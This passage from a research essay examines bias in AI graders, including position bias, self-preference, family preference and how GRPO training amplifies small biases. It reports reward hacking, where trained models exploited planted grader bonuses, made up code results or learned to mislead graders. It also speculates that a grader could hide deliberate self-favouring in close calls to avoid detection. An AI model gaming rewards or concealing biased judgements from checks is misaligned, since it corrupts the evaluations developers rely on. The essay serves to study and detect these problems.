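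The timing suggests that sanctions and closer checks made judges more careful, but Liu and Shen had no comparison group of judges who weren't subject to them. The ISU also widened the scale for marking moves in 2018/19, from between −3 and +3 to between −5 and +5, which could have changed the measured premium. The new scale cannot explain the whole drop, because the premium on composition and the other general marks, whose scale had not changed, fell from about 2.7 to 2.0 percent at the same time.

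In second programmes, the premium for compatriots fell from 1.75 percent in the four seasons up to 2021/22 to 1.39 percent in the four seasons after, but the penalty on rivals who skated before the compatriot stayed at about 0.22 percent. This is possibly because a small deduction from each of several rivals is harder to notice than a large bonus for one skater. An AI grader that scores answers one at a time could likewise favour a model by marking its closest competitors slightly low. A developer who checked only the favoured model's scores would miss that part of the bias.

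### Vote trading, or resisting a colleague's bias

Judges can also go along with a colleague's bias by trading votes, each favouring the other's compatriots. The best-known case came at the 2002 Winter Olympics, where a Russian skating pair beat a Canadian pair. A French judge admitted inflating the Russians' marks under pressure from the French federation, in exchange for Russian support in ice dance, but later denied it. The ISU suspended the judge, and the Canadians also received gold medals.

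The economist Eric Zitzewitz published evidence in 2006 that the problem went beyond one scandal. *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) explains that skaters with a compatriot on the panel got higher marks from the other judges too, compared with events where they had no compatriot judge. Most of the benefit of having a compatriot judge came from the other judges' marks. Skaters even benefited from compatriot judges on the panels of other events, as one would expect if judges traded votes between events.

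Ski-jumping judges also favoured their compatriots. But when one of the five judges came from a jumper's country, the other four marked that jumper slightly lower, which left the jumper no better off. For example, if one judge adds 0.4 points and each of the other four takes off 0.1, the average does not change.

Zitzewitz attributes much of the difference to how the two sports chose their judges. Ski jumping's international federation selected the Olympic judges and tended to pick the least biased, whereas skating left the choice to national federations, which tended to pick the most biased. Ski-jumping judges showed less favouritism in lower-level competitions than in more important ones, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics, while skating judges showed more.

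Liu and Shen doubt that the higher marks from colleagues are good evidence of vote trading. A national federation may be keener to send a judge when it expects one of its skaters to do well. That skater would then get higher marks from the whole panel when a compatriot is judging, even without a deal. Judges may also want to be polite to a colleague whose compatriot is skating, now that the ISU publishes judges' names.

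Liu and Shen compared each skater's marks with and without a compatriot elsewhere on the panel, and at first found the pattern that Zitzewitz had described. With a compatriot on the panel, each of the other judges gave the skater 0.27 percent more. Across eight judges that adds up to about 2.2 percent, slightly more than the 2.0 percent that the compatriot judge added in the same analysis. But after Liu and Shen allowed for signs of the skater's current quality, such as start position, past results at world championships and choice of choreographer, the other judges' extra marks fell by about half, to 0.14 percent per judge, and were no longer statistically significant. A smaller effect remained in the marks for composition, presentation and skating skills.

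The new estimate does not rule out vote trading, because even 0.14 percent from each of eight judges would add up to more than half of the compatriot judge's own premium. At competitions that drew their panels at random, federations had less control over when their judges took part. The estimate for those competitions was again 0.27 percent, but it was so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or more than twice as large.

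## Do AI graders lean most when answers are nearly equal?

An AI grader may favour the answer it is shown first or an answer it wrote itself. The first tendency, called position bias, is easier to measure. A researcher has the AI grade the same pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. If this order swap changes the winner, and the grader normally repeats its verdict when nothing changes, then the order decided one of the two verdicts.

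A constant position bias would cause such flips only in near-ties. Suppose that coming first adds 0.1 points to an answer's score and the grader makes no random errors. Swapping the answers then flips its verdict only when the true gap between them is smaller than 0.1. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, this happens in about 8 percent of pairs. The same bias would change about half as many results if it always favoured one candidate.

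### Verdicts that change with the order

Early work found roughly this pattern. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes a study that counted how often verdicts conflicted when the answers swapped places. Position bias varied with the difference in quality between the answers, and different models preferred different positions. Lin Shi and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges* (2024), reported that verdicts flipped most when the quality gap was small.

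AI graders still often change their verdicts when the order of the two answers is swapped. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight models on 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead graders. Swapping the order changed 32 percent of verdicts for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12 to 15 percent for the models from the Chinese company MiniMax. Graders that picked the better answer more often also changed their verdicts less often.

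Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, measured flips by four small open models on two sets of questions. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer to a hard question with an incorrect one, while MT-Bench consists of more open-ended requests. They also recorded how strongly each model favoured one verdict over the other just before giving it, and used this margin to predict flips. The last column gives the chance that a pair that flipped was ranked as more likely to flip than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

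| Grader | Verdicts flipped, JudgeBench | Verdicts flipped, MT-Bench | How well the margin predicted flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 17.2% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 17.3% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 19.2% | 0.52 |

Random variation did not cause these flips. When Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 pairs with the answers in the same order, no verdict changed, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts.

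If flips came only from pairs that looked like near-ties to the grader, the margin should predict them well. It predicted them fairly well for Qwen3-8B and hardly at all for Llama. This test isn't decisive, because the models wrote brief reasoning before the verdict, which may have removed any uncertainty by that point. The JudgeBench results are stronger evidence. All four models flipped more often there, even though one answer was right and the other wrong, which suggests that a large difference in quality does not prevent flips if the grader has trouble detecting it.

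A small difference between answers does not guarantee inconsistent verdicts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, with the answers in random order. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority. But the disagreement was concentrated in a minority of questions. For half of the questions, no more than about 5 percent of the verdicts disagreed with the majority, and for roughly a third, none did. These figures mix position bias with random variation, and the study had no clearly unequal pairs for comparison.

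### When the two answers are identical

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, asked graders to compare an answer with itself, so the quality gap was zero, and let them declare a tie. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 95.8 percent of 4,000 comparisons and Qwen3.5-9B in 99.6 percent. The third grader, one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, did so in only 42.3 percent, and otherwise mostly chose the copy shown first.

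DeepSeek and Qwen did show position bias in a separate test, however. Gondara and colleagues showed each grader 500 pairs of answers in both orders and had it rate them from −2 (a strong win for the second answer) to +2 (a strong win for the first). After they separated the preference for an answer from the preference for a position, DeepSeek and Qwen leaned towards the second position by 0.33 points, and Nemotron leaned towards the first by 0.89.

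A constant bias of 0.33 should also have appeared when the graders compared identical answers. It did not, probably because identical texts are easy to recognise as equal, while two different answers of similar quality are harder to judge. For these two graders, then, bias depended on how hard the answers were to compare, and a quality gap of zero was not enough to produce it.

The direction of the bias matters when a developer always lists candidates in the same order. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments that always showed the grader the earlier-listed candidate first. From groups of four answers, DeepSeek chose the last one listed 44.6 percent of the time, and Nemotron chose the first one 67.5 percent of the time. Without position bias, each figure would have been about 25 percent.

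### A test that uses only near-ties

Self-preference is an AI grader's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies. It is harder to measure than position bias because a good model's answers may in fact be better. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether their graders had it, partly because rewriting an answer in another model's style may also change its quality.

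*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 requests, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to the same request counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

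Yang and colleagues next checked that each model could grade at all, because a model that chooses at random would show no self-preference but would not be a fair grader in any useful sense. They gave each model 100 pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points and required it to pick the better answer at least 80 percent of the time. Thirteen of the 20 models passed.

Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted a preference only if the model chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had the model compare two answers by other models, both equal in quality to its own, and counted how often it chose a pre-designated one in both orders. They subtracted this rate from the rate at which the model chose its own answer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, for instance, chose its own answer 74.1 percent of the time and the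 designated answer 43.4 percent of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 percentage points.

The table shows seven of the thirteen models that passed the grading test.

| Grader | Chose its own answer in both orders | Chose another model's designated answer in both orders | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
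| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −4.3 points |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −15.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. More accurate graders were not reliably fairer. LongCat graded the clearly unequal pairs most accurately, with 87 percent correct, but also had the largest self-preference. When Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased models compare the answers on each of the five qualities separately, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5 percent.

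Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove both position bias and a general liking for some style, but it corrects only for position bias. The designated answer is chosen arbitrarily, so a grader that always stuck to its choice would pick it about half the time, whatever style the grader liked. For example, a model that writes short answers and prefers them would pick its own answer in most comparisons, while its baseline would stay near 50 percent. LongCat's 31 points could therefore come from a preference for some style, even if it cannot recognise its own writing.

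The pairs may also be less equal than they look. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same answer, more than twice the largest gap at which two answers counted as equal. Averaging their scores helps. When three human experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality, they agreed with the automatic method on 79.8 percent of pairs. In some of the remaining pairs, one answer was probably better and the grader was right to choose it.

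### What near-ties cannot reveal

A study that only compares answers of nearly equal quality can't show that graders are unbiased when the gap is wider, just as the NBA's reviews of close games provide no evidence about one-sided ones. Yang and colleagues found large leans between answers of equal quality, but they would have found the same thing if the graders leaned just as strongly towards much worse answers.

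For two models, the researchers also counted answers as equal if their scores differed by up to 0.75 points, instead of requiring identical scores. With this wider definition, LongCat's self-preference fell from 33.6 to 26.6 points, and Claude's bias against its own answers shrank from 21.4 to 19.6. A constant bias would produce this pattern because it is less able to overcome larger gaps. But 0.75 points is not much more than the usual disagreement between GPT-5 and Gemini, so even the widest test included only answers with nearly equal scores.

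Yang and colleagues used the pairs with gaps of at least 2.5 points only to check whether a model could grade, but those pairs could also have helped show whether self-preference persists when the gap is large. To find out, a researcher would need to compare a grader's errors when its own answer is the worse one with its errors when neither answer is its own.

### Do models prefer their own answers because they are better?

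Larger gaps between answers are easier to study when questions have a known correct answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, and were usually right to do so. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its own was the correct one 96.6 percent of the time.

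When the same model's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time in mathematics and 73 percent of the time on factual questions. Stronger models generally chose their own answers even more often in such cases, although they gave fewer wrong answers overall.

These results are compatible because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose there are 100 pairs with one correct answer each, and the grader's own answer is correct in 95. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five, 95 of its 99 votes for itself are right, but it has also endorsed four of its five mistakes. A developer who checked only how often those votes were right would see a 96 percent success rate and might conclude that there was no problem.

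Chen and colleagues' results appear to contradict the idea that AI graders lean only in close cases, because a right answer and a wrong one are not close in quality.

### A near-tie for one grader but not another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer another explanation. A model that got a question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is right, no matter who wrote the answers. It would then often choose the wrong answer, which would be its own.

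To test this, the researchers replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing correct answer. If the grader favours its own work, it should choose its own wrong answer more often than the other model's. For tasks with no single correct answer, such as news summaries, they used other AI models to decide which answer was worse. The table gives some of the results.

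| Grader and task | Chance of choosing its own wrong or inferior answer | Chance of choosing another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, factual questions | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

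Across 37,448 queries, the comparison removed an average of 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the earlier methods had measured. Only about half of the original findings remained statistically significant.

The average reduction understates how much bias remains in some models, because it is pulled up by cases such as GPT-4, where the preference turned negative and the reduction exceeded 100 percent. For Qwen2.5-72B, between 31 and 40 percent of the original preference remained in mathematics, factual questions and programming. The mathematics figure is based on only 20 questions, but the model's preference was significant in all three subjects.

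Even this remainder may not be self-preference, because one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined graders comparing one correct and one incorrect solution to mathematics problems. When the correct solution came from the weaker of the two models, the graders often chose it less than 20 percent of the time, far less than if they had guessed. The paper suggests that this is because stronger models express themselves more convincingly. Questions that mislead a strong model may also tend to mislead the grader in the same way. Either explanation could make Qwen2.5-72B prefer its own wrong answers to a weaker model's without any preference for itself. Roytburg and colleagues found that the replacement answers came from models of broadly similar ability, which makes these explanations less likely but does not rule them out.

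The ambiguity that makes a grader prone to bias may therefore come from its limited ability rather than from the answers being close in quality. A correct proof is much better than a flawed one, but a grader that can't follow either may see them as nearly equal. The simple model of perceptual bias also predicts this. In the earlier example, a famous name shifted the estimated quality gap by 0.1. If the grader's perception were typically off by 2 instead of 0.5, the same name would shift the estimate by 0.4 for the same answers.

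So a developer who looks for bias only in pairs with similar scores could miss much of it. It would also help to check pairs on questions that the grader itself answers wrongly, however far apart the two scores are.

If lack of understanding is the cause, letting the grader reason before it decides should help. Chen and colleagues found that it did, and that models trained to reason at length were the least likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who compared the grader's own mistakes with other models' mistakes, found that self-preference fell in some cases but tended to rise in the Qwen models and on factual questions. Reasoning can help a grader find an error, but it can also lead the grader back to its earlier wrong answer.

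### Professional work and related models

Most of these experiments used models that were no longer among the best by late 2026. Newer models also cannot do some tasks well. The research group Epoch AI tested them on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks and holds the models to the standard expected of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met that standard.

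If bias depends on how well the grader understands the work, tasks like these are a good place to look for it in recent models. A researcher could have a model judge its own output against better human work, then judge another model's equally good output against the same human work. This would help distinguish a preference for its own work from a preference for AI work in general.

A grader can also favour models that learned from it. Developers often train a new model, called the student, on answers written by an existing one. If the existing model is then the grader, the student may do well because it has picked up the grader's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the grader and the model that wrote the training data were the same, where one descended from the other, and where both belonged to the same family. They found that graders favoured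 the related students, and that this bias was harder to detect than previously known ones.

A developer could exclude all of the grader's own answers from the comparison and still get a biased result, much as a skating federation could ban judges from marking their own pupils and still have them mark their compatriots. The link between grader and student may also be hard to trace if the student's developer does not disclose where its training data came from.

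Such relationships also make self-preference harder to measure. Yang and colleagues' 20 models included several from the same families, such as three DeepSeek models and three Llama models. If a grader favors related models' answers almost as much as its own, comparing it with those models will make its self-preference look smaller. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate self-preference from family preference.

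### Leaning on purpose

All of this can happen without any intent to favor one side. A deliberately biased grader would be different, because it could choose when to lean.

Yang and colleagues call a model a "Machiavellian Judge" if it passes their grading test but favours its own answers by more than 8 points, and they describe its self-preference as strategic. Their evidence does not support that description. Six models could recognise much better answers in one test and preferred their own in another, but a model that favoured its own style without any strategy would probably do the same.

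Skating judges stopped marking down rivals once it could no longer help their compatriot, which suggests their bias was deliberate. The self-preference experiments did not vary the stakes, so they provide no comparable evidence for or against deliberate bias in AI graders.

These experiments did not label the answers with their authors' names, so a grader that meant to favour itself would also need some way to recognise its own work. According to Chen and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more strongly. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated that study's experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries. Self-interest also does not easily explain why nine models in Yang and colleagues' study leaned against themselves.

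The pattern of errors is also evidence against careful cheating. Favouring a side by choosing a wrong mathematics answer over a right one is risky, because anyone with the answer key can see the mistake. A grader trying to avoid detection would do better to limit its bias to pairs such as the two showerhead answers, where nobody could call either choice wrong.

A more direct test of intent would give a grader the same pairs under different conditions. The researcher could tell the grader in one version that the verdict will decide which model a company keeps, and in another that it is only for practice. The researcher could also vary whether the grader expects a person to check its work. An unintended position bias or style preference should stay about the same. If the grader leaned further towards one side when the verdict mattered, and less when it expected a check, that would be much better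 evidence of intent than any amount of self-preference measured under fixed conditions.

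## What can a biased AI grader change when its verdicts train or select models?

A biased referee changes one match at a time, but an AI grader's verdicts can also determine which of many models a developer keeps and which behaviors the next model learns. A bias that rarely matters in a single comparison can therefore still have a large effect. Near-ties for first place are more common when a developer is choosing the best of many models, and training applies the same small bias thousands of times.

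### Picking the best of many candidates

Suppose a developer wants to keep the best of several versions of a model, and the versions' quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the versions write in a chatty style. The style does not affect quality, but the grader adds 0.1 to each chatty version's score. This changes the winner when the best version is not chatty and a chatty one is less than 0.1 behind.

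| Candidates | Best two within 0.1 of each other | Bias changes the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 4.3% |
| 100 | 22.5% | 6.3% |

The best two candidates are within 0.1 of each other four times as often in a field of 100 as in a field of two. The share of winners changed by the grader's bias grows more slowly, because the best two in a large field often have the same style, so the bias favors neither.

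If the grader instead favours only one candidate, such as its own model, that candidate's chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.8 percent against one rival, but only from 1 to 1.28 percent against 99 rivals, because it is seldom near the top. Large fields therefore matter most when many candidates share the favoured trait, as they might if several developers trained their models on the grader's answers.

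### How training magnifies a near-tie

Many developers train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and the grader scores each one. The training program then compares each score with the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation, or spread:

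normalised reward = (score − group average) / group spread

Answers with a positive normalised reward become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. The further the reward is from zero, the stronger this effect.

Suppose the eight answers are equally good, but four have a trait that the grader slightly favours. Those four score 0.71 and the others 0.70. The average is 0.705 and the spread is 0.005, so the normalised rewards are +1 and −1, a difference of 2. In a group with a spread of 0.2, the same 0.01 gap in scores becomes a difference of only 0.05 in normalised rewards. The same bias therefore has 40 times as much effect on training in the near-tie.

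Halving the bias would not help in the near-tied group, because scores of 0.705 and 0.70 also give normalised rewards of +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two answers, the division always keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. But an exact tie has no effect, because the training program discards a group whose scores are all identical.

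Near-ties can therefore supply most of the push towards a trait even if they are uncommon. Suppose one group in ten is like the example above and the other nine have a spread of 0.2. The average push is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.245, and the near-ties provide about 80 percent of it. Without the division by the spread, they would provide 10 percent.

The example assumes that the grader makes no random errors. If each score also varied randomly by about 0.05, the group's spread would be about 0.05, and the bias would make a difference of 0.2 instead of 2. Random errors would hide the bias in any one group, since they would typically shift the difference between the two kinds of answer by about 0.7. Averaged over 1,000 groups, they would shift it by only about 0.02, while the bias would still shift it by 0.2.

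Finer scores can also turn exact ties into near-ties. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had graders give whole-number scores from 0 to 9, but trained models on an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigned to each. This helps separate answers that would otherwise get the same score, but it also lets a very small bias affect training.

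### How small pushes add up

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how a trait spreads with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. For a trait that is visible in the answers, it reads:

change in the trait's average level = covariance of w and the trait

Here w is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The trait becomes more common if the update tends to raise the probability of answers that have it.

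Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers have the trait, and each update raises the odds of the trait by 1 percent. The first update adds only 0.09 percentage points, but after about 440 updates, 90 percent of the answers will have the trait. Liu and colleagues trained their models for up to 1,200 updates.

### Criticism of dividing by the spread

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticised the division because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. It proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's average but does not divide by the spread. Another variant, RLOO, compares each answer with the average of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that RLOO gives the same result as Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor. Under either method, a difference of 0.01 counts as 0.01 in every group, so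 the bias can still build up, but in proportion to its size.

The original criticism concerned answers marked right or wrong, where the extra weight is limited. With eight answers, the spread is 0.5 if four are right and 0.33 if seven are, so dividing by the spread gives the second group about 1.5 times as much weight. Graded scores allow far larger distortions. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) studied models that recommend items and are rewarded according to how many people named each item. An item named by one of 40 people could get the same normalised reward as an item named by all 40. The paper calls this a worst case, and one of its models trained well despite the division.

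*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested removing the division on open-ended requests, with rewards from a reward model, a grader trained to output a score. Removing it raised a Llama model's win rate from 57.0 to 61.2 percent on one benchmark and from 61.1 to 68.1 percent on a creative-writing test. Removing it made little difference in mathematics, where rewards were 0 or 1. The paper attributes the improvement to random errors being amplified less, so the results do not measure how much bias the division amplified.

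The evidence from other checkable tasks is similar. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants on school mathematics problems. Their average accuracies ranged from 49.7 to 53.7 percent, with little sign that dropping the division mattered. But in *AlphaBet* (2026), a study of models that forecast events, the division made the models' stated probabilities too extreme while leaving accuracy about the same.

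### What models learned from biased graders

The oldest evidence is about answer length. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Stiennon and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model's answers grew longer during training on human preferences, and Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that the added length could inflate benchmark scores. But longer answers may also be better, so these results do not show how much of the growth came from bias.

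Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to an AI grader. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and added 0.5 to the score of every answer that had a chosen trait. The traits were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular format. They tested each trait on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for answering health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases.

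| Tasks and favoured trait | Step at which exploitation began | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no bonus | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health, no bonus | – | 47.4 |
| Health, phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

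Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on the health test. Training with self-praise lowered both scores.

The model generally discovered a bonus sooner if answers with the trait were already more likely to be good. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two cases where the model never exploited the bonus, the trait was too rare for it to discover in time. They also varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. A larger bonus sped up discovery but barely affected how fast the trait became more common afterwards. They attribute this to how hard each trait is to produce. The division by the spread may also have contributed, because a larger bonus increases the spread too.

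A bonus of 0.5 is very large, since Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.5 without the bonus. Their experiment shows that models learn large biases, but it doesn't show that they learn a bias of 0.01 from near-ties. A direct test would train the same model with a bonus of 0.01, both with and without the division.

Liu and colleagues studied graders with unintended biases. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller models as graders to imitate its scores. They then used these graders to train other models. Models trained with graders that didn't reason before scoring got ever higher scores from those graders, but eventually got lower scores from gpt-oss-120b. Models trained with graders that reasoned first did better by gpt-oss-120b's scores, although those graders had agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more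 often before they were used for training. But these models had partly learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b too.

A case from OpenAI's own products is closer to a near-tie. The company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained them to adopt a "Nerdy" personality if the user chose it, and the reward for this personality tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, such answers scored higher than other answers to the same problem. A goblin in a metaphor hardly affects an answer's quality, so this preference could decide between otherwise equal answers.

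Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but two-thirds of the mentions of "goblin". During training, the reward that favored the word applied only to answers with this personality, but use of the word grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. OpenAI thinks that reusing the models' answers as training examples contributed to the spread. The company did not report how much higher answers with the word scored, so we cannot tell how small a bias was enough to cause this.

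### What keeps a bias from building up

A bias builds up only if it keeps rewarding something the model can control. A model can learn to write longer answers or mention goblins, but it cannot choose whether the grader sees its answer first. If the developer randomises the order of the answers, position bias acts as random error during training.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares how random and systematic grading errors affect models trained on arithmetic. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Accepting every answer that contained the word "python", even when the answer was wrong, did far more harm. The models learned to write code they could not run and then make up its result, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

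Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted wrong answers close to the right one. The models ended up less accurate when it accepted such answers on only one side, for example only those that were too high, than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided grader made fewer errors at the start. The researchers suggest that the one-sided errors taught the models to overestimate or underestimate.

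Rewards from other sources can dilute a grader's bias. Suppose a program's check for correctness makes up 90 percent of the reward and the AI grader's score makes up 10 percent. A bias of 0.01 in the score then becomes 0.001 in the reward. If four of the eight answers are correct, the group's spread is about 0.45, and the bias makes a difference of only 0.002 after normalisation. But if all eight are correct and the grader scores them 0.71 and 0.70 as before, the difference is 2 again. *EFRame* (2025) warns of the same problem with rewards for length or format, which dominate when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong.

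Using an accurate grader at some training steps can limit the damage from a faulty one. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker at one step in ten, models trained with the milder errors recovered most of their accuracy. In most cases they still learned the behaviour that the faulty grader rewarded, but combined it with correct answers. For the "python" error, using the checker at one step in ten did not prevent the collapse, but using it at every second step did.

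Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which may weaken what it learns from a biased grader. In *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a reward model strongly favoured a planted behaviour, but the preference of the model trained on its scores was only 17 to 23 percent as strong. Liu and colleagues did not penalise movement from the starting point because doing so had not improved their results.

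Tasks with a definite right answer leave a grader little room for bias, but a model can pick up a habit in training even when the grader is accurate. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint that named one of the four options. When the hints were right at least half the time during training, the model learned to follow them, and after 100 updates it followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. It did not learn to follow hints that were right 25 percent of the time or less.

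Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found a similar effect with open-ended requests. A trait spread through training when the model's better answers tended to have it, even though the people and models ranking the answers did not favour the trait itself. It did not spread when answers with and without it were equally good. A developer who sees a trait spread during training therefore cannot assume that the grader favoured it. To find out, the developer would need to compare the grader's scores for equally good answers with and without the trait.

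## How much data does it take to detect bias hidden in close calls?

A fair grader decides about half of all close calls in favour of any one side, so a single call, such as the last strike against Perdomo, is almost no evidence of bias. A long series can be strong evidence, because if a fair grader compares two equally good sides 1,000 times, a particular side will win 540 or more only about once in 160 such series.

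How many comparisons an investigator needs depends on the size of the bias. In the earlier example, quality gaps have a standard deviation of 1, and a grader who makes no random errors adds 0.1 to one side's score. The favoured side then wins 54 percent of the time instead of 50. By the usual standards, the investigator should wrongly accuse a fair grader at most 5 percent of the time (the significance level) and catch a biased one at least 80 percent of the time (the power). If the favoured side wins a share p of the comparisons, that takes:

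comparisons needed ≈ ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target. With p = 0.54, the required sample is about 1,200 close calls. Detecting a bias half as large takes about 4,900, because halving the bias roughly quadruples the sample needed.

This calculation assumes that the two sides are equally good on average. If one side were better by 0.1, it would win 54 percent of the time under a fair grader too, and collecting more comparisons would not separate bias from quality. It also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Grading 100 pairs of answers twelve times each produces 1,200 verdicts, but much less information than grading 1,200 different pairs.

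### Looking only at near-ties

An independent measure of quality can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Suppose it identifies the near-ties, defined as pairs with a gap below 0.1, but not which side is better. A fair grader would split these pairs about evenly, while the biased grader gives all of them to the favoured side. With a fair grader, six near-ties in a row would go to the same side 3.1 percent of the time, and ten in a row 0.2 percent of the time. Near-ties make up about 8 percent of all comparisons, so finding six to ten of them takes roughly 75 to 125 comparisons.

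Random errors by the grader can eliminate this advantage. The table compares a grader that makes none with one whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Grader and method | Favoured side's win rate | Cases tested | Comparisons needed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, all cases | 54% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| No noise, near-ties only | 100% | 6 to 10 | 75 to 125 |
| Noise of 0.5, all cases | 53.6% | 1,500 | 1,500 |
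| Noise of 0.5, near-ties only | 58% | 315 | 3,900 |
| Noise of 0.5, all cases, adjusted for the quality gap | 53.6% | 620 | 620 |

With a noisy grader, the bias also changes some results where the gap is larger. Looking only at near-ties discards that evidence, so it is better to keep every comparison and use the measure to work out how often each side should have won.

Errors in the measure also increase the amount of data needed. If the measure is typically off by 0.2, some apparent near-ties are not near-ties, and even a biased grader with no noise will give the favoured side only about 69 percent of the apparent near-ties. The investigator then needs about 55 apparent near-ties, or roughly 700 comparisons.

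Outside baseball, such a measure rarely exists. Researchers have instead looked for situations in which differences in quality cancel out.

### Several judges, one performance

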